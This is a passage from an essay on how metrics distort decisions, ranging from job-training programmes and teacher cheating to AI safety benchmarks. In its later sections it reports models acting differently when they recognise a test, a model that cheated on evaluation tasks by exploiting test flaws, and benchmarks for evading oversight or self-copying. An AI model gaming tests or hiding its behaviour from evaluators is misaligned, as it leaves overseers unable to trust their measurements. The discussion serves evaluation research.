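The results suggest that the indicators contained almost no information about who benefited. Only seven of the 32 relationships were statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level, and about three would be expected to be by chance alone. Three of the seven were positive, so the results don't show that the indicators reliably pointed the wrong way.

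Measuring results soon after training made the problem worse. A trainee who continues studying after the course may have no job 13 weeks later but earn more in the end, while one who takes the first job on offer looks like an immediate success. Heckman and colleagues reviewed six other studies of such programmes, and four had similar results. The most favourable study covered a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Its trainees had similar backgrounds and received the same training for the same occupation, so differences in their later outcomes were better evidence of how much they had gained.

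Indicators like these can also lead staff to offer the wrong service. In one of Heckman and colleagues' invented examples, classroom training does more for one group of clients and help with job hunting does more for another, but help with job hunting always produces better short-run figures. If staff choose the most useful service for each group, the benefit is 100 for the first group and 40 for the second. If they choose by the indicator, everyone gets help with job hunting and the first group's benefit falls to 40. An analyst who saw only data from after staff began choosing by the indicator would find the same indicators and the same benefits in both groups, and could not tell that the first group had lost 60.

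*Cream skimming*, in which centres pick applicants who were likely to find work anyway, turned out to matter less than many critics had feared. Assuming trainees would have kept the same earnings rank without the programme, women from the 20th to the 90th percentile of earnings all gained roughly $800 over 18 months. Choosing the more promising women within that range would therefore have changed the total benefit very little.

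The study's 16 centres volunteered, and many of its subgroup estimates are imprecise. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the standards made staff work harder, because comparing subgroups wouldn't reveal an effect that raised every trainee's gain by the same amount. Barnow and Smith, who also study these programmes, think an ideal system would directly reward gains in earnings, along with service to people who are hard to help. But measuring those gains would require a control group, and few local offices could run an experiment every year to award bonuses.

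### Catching teachers who cheat

School tests seem safer because a pupil's answers directly record what the pupil knows, as long as the pupil gave them. In Chicago, test results became much more important after the school system's leadership changed in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt examined answers to a standard test from every pupil in grades 3 to 8 between 1993 and 2000 to find classrooms where a teacher or administrator had changed them.

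They first looked for scores that rose and then fell back. Good teaching should leave pupils with knowledge they still have a year later, but altered answer sheets don't. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain against others in the same grade and subject. If $r_t$ is its percentile rank this year, written as a fraction, and $r_{t+1}$ is the same pupils' rank the year after, the suspicion score is

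$$S = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

A typical class ranks at 0.5 in both years and scores 0.5. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 one year and 0.5 the next, for a score of 1.15. A class that falls from 0.95 to 0.05 scores about 1.8.

They then looked for strange patterns in the answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have occurred by chance. For example, it is suspicious if fifteen weak pupils all get the last five questions right, but not if ten bright pupils all get the first five right. They also checked how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, whether the matching was concentrated on certain questions, and whether the class missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

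Either sign can occur innocently, but the two are almost unrelated in honest classrooms, whereas cheating produces both. If each sign appeared innocently in 10% of classes, only about 1% should show both by coincidence, so a larger share would suggest cheating. Jacob and Levitt used this reasoning to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses subtler tricks such as giving pupils extra time. It also missed many moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves.

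*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports a better check on its predictions than most studies of gaming have. In spring 2002, the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classrooms that the method had selected, under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms under suspicion, while the comparison classrooms kept their gains.

Cheating was also more common when the stakes were higher. After 1996 it rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others, and it was less common where many pupils' scores didn't count officially. Most classrooms still showed no sign of serious cheating, and Jacob and Levitt cite several studies in which linking rewards to test scores may have improved pupils' achievement. Some researchers also found that schools shifted teaching toward tested subjects and placed more pupils in special education.

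### Whether governments have loosened their targets

*Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* warns that staff learn an indicator's weaknesses as they work with it, so officials should expect to revise their measures regularly. In 2017, for example, the NHS removed an incentive to cheat when it revised the English ambulance target. After trials, it replaced the eight-minute limit for the most urgent calls with a target average of seven minutes and a requirement to reach nine in ten patients within 15 minutes. Under the old rule, changing a record from eight and a half minutes to just under eight turned a failure into a success, but the same change barely affects an average.

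Other changes have gone back and forth. In 2010 a new British government lowered the share of emergency patients that hospitals had to deal with within four hours from 98% to 95%. Hospitals later missed the lower target for years, and officials set easier interim goals, such as 78% by March 2026. In January 2025 the NHS in England cut its national priorities for the coming year from 32 to 18, but in September the government began publishing league tables of trusts, which closely resemble the old star ratings. New Zealand dropped its national targets for public services in 2018, and a different government introduced new ones in 2024. In the United States, a 2015 law kept annual school tests but gave states more say over what to do about low scores.

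These reversals don't show whether looser targets lead to better services. Waits in England grew during the 2010s, but health spending was also growing more slowly than before, and the pandemic then disrupted care. Governments seem to have changed targets mostly because hospitals couldn't meet them or because new ministers had taken office.

### Which lessons apply to AI evaluation

The job-training study applies most directly to AI evaluation suites because its indicators failed without anyone cheating. A trainee's wage after a course doesn't show how much the course raised it. Similarly, a model's score on biology questions doesn't show how much further a novice could get with the model than with a search engine and a textbook, which is what someone worried about biological weapons needs to know. A developer can measure this with a controlled trial in which only some novices have the model.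 Such trials are slow and expensive, so a suite built from cheap tests will tend to leave them out.

The multitask model applies only if someone changes their work because of the scores. A developer whose release date depends on the suite is under pressure to do so, but a government institute creates no such pressure if it tests a finished model once and nobody sees the results in advance. The developer's safety researchers have limited time, so they may spend less of it on the unmeasured risks if they spend more on the measured ones. Whether they do depends on $C_{12}$, and a developer may avoid the problem by hiring a separate team for the unmeasured risks.

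Deliberate gaming in public services is harder to compare with AI evaluation, since a test suite may have no official or teacher to falsify its results. But a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly do. Bevan and Hood describe a similar difficulty with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to his past records, would have identified him in 1988, but if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his murders below it. Bevan and Hood recommend unpredictable checks and visits in person. Evaluators can similarly use secret tests and watch how a model behaves in ordinary use.

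The success of the English waiting-time targets is the result that transfers least well to AI safety evaluation. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so a hospital that really shortened them did some good even if it neglected other things. A developer that raises its model's refusal rate may have done no good at all, because hardly anyone wants a higher refusal rate for its own sake.

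## Why numbers outweigh what has no number, and why judgement alone is no cure

Numbers can sway a decision even when they are accurate and nobody is rewarded for improving them. A committee deciding whether to release an AI model might receive a table of test scores and a few paragraphs on how the model could affect users' autonomy. Its members may give the scores more weight even if they care as much about autonomy as about what the tests measure.

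### When only one attribute has a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this tendency with more than 23,000 people. In most of them, people chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly picked which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph.

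In one experiment, people imagined promoting one of two software engineers. The first was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% against 80%), and the second was more likely to stay at the company (90% against 70%). When both attributes appeared as numbers, 27.9% of people chose the first engineer. When both appeared in words, such as "almost certain" for 95%, 32.7% did, not a significant difference. The share choosing the first engineer rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement had a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying did. The participants knew which percentage each phrase stood for, so the words gave the same information as the numbers.

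Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*, and found it in a wide range of choices:

| Choice | People | Chose an option when the number favoured it | Chose it when the number favoured its rival | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference location | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
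| Engineer to promote | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker to hire, with a bonus at stake | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Charity, national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The hiring experiment shows that the effect can cost people money. Participants hired a real worker and earned a bonus for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in two other games, only one of which predicted trivia performance well. Those who saw the less useful score as a number earned 6% less.

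Chang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to *comparison fluency*, or how easily people can compare two values. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but judging the distance between "almost certain" and "very good chance" takes more thought. When the researchers made the numbers harder to compare, the effect disappeared. In a choice between two park projects, scores of 75/100 and 25/100 shifted choices by 9 points toward the project the scores favoured. The equivalent scores of 51/68 and 23/92 shifted choices by about 6 points the other way.

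The effect was also stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but scores on a short numeracy test made no clear difference. AI developers and testing institutes presumably employ many people who feel comfortable with numbers.

The experiments tested quick choices between two options, mostly made by people filling in online surveys. A release committee has weeks to deliberate and can ask questions. Chang and colleagues also suggest that people may resist numbers in moral decisions, where putting a figure on something can feel distasteful. The experiments are strong evidence that the tendency exists, but they don't show how large it would be in a decision about an AI system.

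### Why the same number can seem important or meaningless

Numbers don't always outweigh what has no number. In an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996), people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the neat one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the neat one and $27 for the torn one.

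The number of entries matters more than a torn cover to anyone who plans to use a dictionary. But as Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, points out, 20,000 entries doesn't mean much to someone looking at a single dictionary, while a torn cover is obviously a defect. Hsee used the term *evaluability* for how easily a person can judge whether a value is good or bad. In another experiment, Hsee (1998), people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones.

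Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which people's preferences changed when they saw the options side by side. A later replication, *Choice Bracketing revisited*, partly confirmed this with two job candidates. People clearly preferred one candidate when they saw them one at a time, but when they saw both together, that preference disappeared but did not reverse.

A developer's report usually makes numbers easy to judge. A score of 62 on a biology test means little by itself, but readers can see a 14-point improvement if the report also gives the previous model's score of 48. Few reports could offer a similar comparison for a model's effect on friendships. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes how people give more weight to attributes that are easier to evaluate, even when they would consider other attributes more relevant after reflection. If committee members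 do the same, they will give friendships less weight than they think friendships deserve.

### How managers come to mistake a measure for the goal

People who work with a measure for a long time can also forget that it is only a proxy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* (2012). For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may start to treat the score on a customer survey as satisfaction itself. This differs from the gaming in English hospitals, where staff who relabelled trolleys as beds knew the difference.

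In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when a manager's pay depended on one measure of a goal than when it depended on several. *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* reports that the presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even without pay tied to it. An AI developer could therefore stop linking bonuses to refusal rates and still have staff who treat the refusal rate as safety.

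Using several measures is a sensible remedy for surrogation, but it doesn't remove metric selection bias if they are all easy to score. Other remedies make people think about the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, found that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in writing, even though nobody could verify the explanations. This is a reason to give evaluators space for written comments next to the scores.

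### Why officials under suspicion prefer rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. An official with secure authority can say that a bridge is worth building and expect others to accept it, but one who faces hostile politicians and rival agencies needs a method that opponents can check.

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required that the benefits of a flood-control project exceed its costs. Railways and electricity companies opposed some projects, and other federal agencies wanted to build their own, so the Corps had to defend its calculations in detail. Agencies counted benefits differently, and their disputes led a federal committee to propose common methods in 1950. French state engineers also calculated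 costs and benefits, but they belonged to a respected elite and could rely more openly on their own judgement.

On this account, a rule can be useful to an official even if it leaves out much of what matters, because its purpose is partly to show that the official didn't play favourites. The rules still left room for discretion, since someone had to estimate the benefits of each dam, and critics accused the Corps of inflating those estimates. But the rules gave critics something specific to dispute.

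AI developers are in a similar position when they judge the safety of a product they sell. The European code of practice requires "measurable" risk tiers, which makes sense if regulators don't want to take a company's word that its product is safe. A developer would be harder to hold to account if it replaced its scores with a statement that its leaders had thought carefully. The demand for numbers therefore isn't simply a mistake that better education would correct.

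### When people adopt a measure as their own goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on Porter but focuses more on what metrics do to people's values. *Value Capture* (2024) describes how people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of those values, which then takes over their reasoning. Someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about steps, even on days when swimming or resting a sore knee would be healthier.

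Surrogation is a confusion about what a measure represents, whereas value capture changes what a person wants. Nguyen's example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants once had to decide what kind of legal education they wanted. After a magazine began ranking the schools, many assumed that they should attend the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

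In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring is enjoyable in games but often draining at work. A chess player can care intensely about winning for an hour and then stop, but a university or company may keep its metrics for decades, and its members can't easily put them aside. Nguyen also argues that even a good metric has a drawback, because it is designed to work across many places and people, and those who adopt it no longer work out what matters in their own situation.

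Defenders of measurement think such critics overlook its benefits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* replies to earlier critics, including the historian Jerry Muller, and argues that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. Muller, though, objected only to excessive and inappropriate measurement. The article doesn't fully answer Nguyen, who objects to letting others define one's values even when they do it well. But people's own values can be conveniently vague. A surgeon who sincerely values good care may not realize that patients aren't getting it until the infection rates show it.

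### Experts against formulas

Even if numbers distract people from what matters, letting experienced people consider everything and decide is not a reliable fix. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules since the 1950s, and the rules have usually predicted outcomes at least as accurately.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of making a prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In *clinical* prediction, an expert judges the available information, while in *statistical* prediction a fixed rule turns it into a forecast. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

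Daniel Kahneman describes a typical study in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Fourteen trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students after interviewing each one for 45 minutes. They also had the students' school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

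In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison, which combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Neither the type of expert nor their experience made much difference. The experts did worse relative to the rules when they had information from an interview, which many people would expect to help them most.

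Expert judgement has often been just as good as a formula. But a formula is usually much cheaper, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify in advance the few cases in which experts will do better.

### Simple rules with rough weights

A sceptic might think the rules won because statisticians had calculated the best possible weights, which nobody could do for a decision about an AI system. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the weights often don't need to be very good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he examined rules of the form

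$$\text{prediction} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is a candidate's score on one attribute, put on a common scale, and each $w$ is that attribute's weight. A *proper* model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. An *improper* model sets them some other way, such as by making them all equal.

Dawes compared several ways of predicting how the University of Oregon's teachers would later rate their graduate students. He measured accuracy as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

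| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's judgement | 0.19 |
| Formula that imitates the committee | 0.25 |
| Fitted weights, tested on new cases | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The formula that imitated the committee did better than the committee because it applied the same policy more consistently. Equal weights did better than fitted ones because the sample was small, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee because it covers only admitted students and so leaves out any weak applicants the committee correctly rejected. But equal weights also did better than human judges in Dawes's other examples.

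### How experts disagree and what they can hide

Expert judgement also varies from one expert to the next. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The book also recounts a 1974 study in which American federal judges read identical reports on hypothetical defendants. Their sentences for the same heroin dealer ranged from one year to ten.

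Two committees might consider everything they thought relevant about the same AI model and still reach opposite decisions, only because their members differ. Structured methods for making expert judgements can reduce this problem, but ordinary meetings do little to prevent it.

An expert who never states their weights can also change them to suit a preferred answer. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked people to evaluate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other had more formal education. People tended to say that whichever quality the man had was more important. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning about the candidates, the discrimination disappeared.

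Developers have a financial reason to do something similar. Suppose a company's new model fails a safety test, and an executive argues that the model's benefits to society outweigh the failure. These benefits may be real, and they may deserve weight even though nobody has measured them. But if the company mentions them only when it wants to release something, it is using them as an excuse. A fixed rule can also be biased, as ImpactPro was when it used healthcare costs to represent need, but outsiders can inspect and test the rule.

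### Why better rules do not justify leaving things out

Research on clinical and statistical prediction mostly concerns how to combine information, and it supports using a fixed rule for that step. It does not show that the rule should include only information a machine can score.

People often supply the inputs to a score. To calculate an Apgar score, the standard check on a newborn baby, a midwife counts the heartbeat but judges colour, muscle tone, breathing and reflexes by looking. She gives each sign 0, 1 or 2 points and adds them up. Hubbard would count all five as measurements.

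Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972) provides more direct evidence. Pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated several features of each sample, as well as the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the ratings of the separate features did predict it. The pathologists had noticed things that mattered but combined them badly. Dawes concluded more generally that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it.

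In the companion-chatbot example, the existing model wins under the original weights, and it still wins, by 0.67 to 0.53, if the company gives all six considerations equal weight. If the company gives equal weight to only the three measured considerations, the new model wins by 0.87 to 0.53. Crude weights won't always be good enough, because the choice of weights matters more when considerations conflict, as they do here. But in this case the company picks the wrong model only when it leaves out the unmeasured considerations.

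A serious objection is that leaving out soft information can be an advantage, as it was in predicting students' grades. The formula ignored the interviews and personal statements, and was still more accurate than most of the counsellors who had read them. Researchers could test this because the students eventually received grades. They could have added a rating of each personal statement to the formula and checked whether its predictions improved. No later result will show whether it was right to release a companion chatbot, so a company can't use the same check to justify leaving out autonomy. Autonomy is also one of the things the company is supposed to care about, whereas the personal statement was only a clue to a student's grades.

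Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows he has just broken his leg, the colleague should ignore the formula. But Meehl warned that experts find such exceptions too often, and that someone should keep count of how they turn out. A release committee could record each time it departs from its rule, and why, so that others can see whether the exceptions always favour release.

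## Which risks AI safety benchmarks cover, and why

A committee deciding whether to release a model usually relies on tests that other people designed. Many of these are public benchmarks, whose makers had to consider what they could afford, how soon they needed results and whether anyone would publish them. These constraints help determine which risks have a metric.

### How practical pressures favour some risks

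In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a safety index that combines four existing public evaluations with one of its own. Each model is tested with harmful and harmless requests on the same kinds of subject. Its score is a weighted average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The company and partners including Nvidia and Microsoft also listed five areas of risk: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and how AI systems interact with people.

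The first version of the index covers parts of only two of these areas, cybersecurity and content. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. It openly acknowledges these gaps and plans to fill them later. Starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns is reasonable, but anyone deciding whether to release an unusually persuasive model would find nothing in the index about manipulation.

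An index has to be comparable across models, which favours risks where the right response is obvious. Every model must face the same requests, and readers must accept the same marking. Both conditions are easy to meet for a request to make a nerve agent, but much harder for a request to write a political speech, which might be honest persuasion or manipulation depending on who uses it and how.

Automatic grading has a similar effect. A program can detect a refusal in a reply, but not harm to a user's friendships. Most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed still relied at least partly on automatic grading. It is attractive because it is fast. Anthropic reports that automated tests can put hundreds of prompts to several versions of a model in minutes.

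The cost of each run favours short tests, but some failures appear only after an agent has worked for a long time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the agent's software shortens it and may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This can happen without an attacker, and a test with only one short prompt won't reveal it.

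Developers release new models too quickly for slow tests to be practical. Transluce, a research organisation, evaluated 77 model variants that developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026, or about three a month. If researchers followed a chatbot's users for two years to see whether they became less independent, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results arrived.

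Reusing old datasets saves work and lets people compare new results with earlier ones, but it also carries over earlier choices about which risks to test. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018. Of these, 165 were only in English, and 137 had code repositories that Solanke classed as stale. A suite built from these benchmarks will contain few tests of how models treat people who write in Swahili or Bengali.

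Publication incentives may explain why so many benchmarks fall out of date. Researchers can publish a paper about a new benchmark but get much less credit for maintaining or translating an old one. They also have reason to choose risks for which a small team can build a dataset within months. Solanke counts 57 new benchmarks in 2023 and reports that 36% of benchmarks are available only as preprints, without peer review. The catalogue lists 46 preprints, or 24% of its 195 benchmarks, so the 36% figure probably excludes benchmarks whose place of publication is unknown.

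None of this proves that practical pressures caused the gaps. Researchers may also avoid a subject because they disagree about what counts as harm, which is closer to the reason Artificial Analysis gives. The two explanations are hard to separate because such disagreement also makes a test expensive to grade.

### Why refusal rates mislead in conversations about self-harm

A benchmark suite can cover a risk and still measure it by whatever is easiest to count. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone built. A model that refused every question about suicide could do well on a test that counts refusals. But a person in crisis may need support and directions to human help, so in the guidance Anthropic considers a refusal to engage "itself, a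 failure", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

A refusal rate can even penalise a reply that is better than a plain refusal. Suppose a user asks about methods of suicide, and the model withholds them but responds kindly and gives the number of a crisis line. A program that looks for refusal phrases may find none and mark the reply as unsafe. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model that notices distress does anything useful about it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

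The guidance also warns against testing only single messages. In the guidance's example, as reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore recommends grading entire conversations and failing a model that gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

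That rule can change a score considerably. In tests of single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. If the model had that same chance of a good reply at every turn, independently of the others, it would get through ten replies without a mistake about 87% of the time, since $0.986^{10} \approx 0.87$. Real turns aren't independent, and users may push harder as they go on, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

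Testers can measure much more than refusals, but it takes a lot of work. Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations with users in mental-health crises, containing more than a million messages, and examined 14 kinds of behaviour. Reading them all at five minutes per conversation would take a person more than 4,000 hours. Transluce found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A refusal rate would be especially unhelpful for the role-play, because whether a model should continue can depend on the story.

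Model graders make tests of this size affordable, but they also make errors. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that a grader may give higher scores to longer replies or to models from its own developer, or pass a harmful reply because it includes a warning. Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's replies, with some human review, although it lists having a model grade itself or a related model among the common faults of evaluations. How much the human review helps depends on how many replies people read and whether they see the model's grade first.

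### What the surveys of benchmarks found

Many suites at least include self-harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see which kinds of risk they cover. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it, using a grid named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense who spoke of "known unknowns".

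| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Fixed prompts that try to get past safeguards |
| Known but poorly understood | 33 | Automated searches for new ways past safeguards |
| Documented in other research but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | Performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Simulations in which several agents start to copy one another |

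The small number in the last row is partly unavoidable, since people can't write prompts for risks they haven't thought of. But researchers have documented the risks in the row above it, so ignorance doesn't explain why only five benchmarks test them. Yu and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mostly use predefined prompts "optimized for ease of measurement".

The scoring is equally simple. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 relied mainly or solely on the share of tests that a model passed or failed. Two models that each fail two prompts in a hundred would get the same score, even if one told cruel jokes and the other gave working instructions for a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they left out, though adding one takes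 almost no effort.

Yu and colleagues also show why exposure can be very unequal even when refusal rates are equal. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. Two of their four published results don't follow from their formula, so the last column below gives corrected values.

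| Subject | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Answered requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,010 |

The printed table swaps the figures for violence (about 11,500) and sexual content (about 1,200). Correcting them makes the paper's point even clearer. The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the model would answer about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as for self-harm.

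These figures are based on the assumptions that every answer is a failure and that real requests resemble the test prompts. They also measure only how often failures happen. Eleven answers that help people hurt themselves could easily matter more than 9,000 explicit stories, so a decision-maker would still need to judge severity.

Another way to study coverage is to compare benchmarks with a regulator's list of risks. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Matteo Prandi and colleagues used a language model to match about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice. More than half of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself to other computers or develop AI on its own.

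Counting questions exaggerates this imbalance, because a multiple-choice benchmark can hold thousands of questions about facts, whereas a test of self-copying may consist of a few long tasks. Capabilities with zero coverage in widely used benchmarks may also be tested elsewhere. For example, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-copying, a few months earlier. But the result still fits the pressures described above, because a question about facts is far cheaper to write, run and grade than a realistic test of escaping human control.

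### When the choice of test changes the answer

Agents can do damage that a chatbot can't, such as deleting files or sending money, and researchers have quickly built agent safety benchmarks. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 from 2023 to 2026 and found that they focus on threats from outside the agent, such as malicious users or instructions hidden in a web page. They cover risks that arise within the agent less thoroughly, such as pursuing a goal in ways its user never wanted. Only two of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity.

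Li and colleagues then ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the study found no sign that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

The four benchmarks can rank models differently without any of them being wrong, because they cover three different risks. A model may be good at refusing malicious users but easily fooled by a web page. Four benchmarks are also too few to show how often rankings disagree in general. But a company that chose a benchmark after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding one that favoured its model.

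Newer projects measure several risks together. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a 17-benchmark tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding *reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting hidden instructions. The tracker also covers "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, so at least some of the manipulation that Artificial Analysis left out can be measured.

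Benchmarks that report a metric with the same name may measure different things. Solanke found three that report a "safety score". One gives credit only if a model leaks no forbidden information, another averages how well the model adapts to individual users, and the third weights answers to medical requests. Putting the three scores in one table would mean comparing different properties. Solanke gives examples of this problem but hasn't counted how often it occurs.

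The rule for scoring a single test can matter just as much. METR, the testing organisation, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Counting cheated attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and a third way of handling them gave about 71 hours.

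Depending on how cheating is scored, the same model behavior produces estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The choice of scoring rule depends on what someone wants to know. Someone asking whether the model can do honest work will count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could do to a computer system might see a clever cheat as evidence of capability.

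### What safety scores have in common

Many different tests may also measure largely the same thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. They took many models' scores on capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce each model's scores to one number that captured most of the differences between models. They then calculated how closely this number correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

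Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could make its models look safer on such tests by making them more capable, and Ren and colleagues called presenting this as progress in safety "safetywashing". Their results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

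A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may really be more truthful. But if scores on most of the safety tests in a suite rise with capability, almost every new model will look safer to a release committee than the one before it, even though greater capability can also make some harms more severe.

Researchers in 2026 have looked for structure within the safety scores themselves. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, put more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 models. They used *item response theory*, a method that test-makers developed for human exams, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In its common form, the chance that a model passes a question is

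$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's level on an underlying trait, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is how sharply the question separates models at different levels. If $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 2, models at levels 0, 1 and 2 pass about 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If $b$ is −3 instead, all three pass more than 99% of the time, so the question is almost useless for ranking them.

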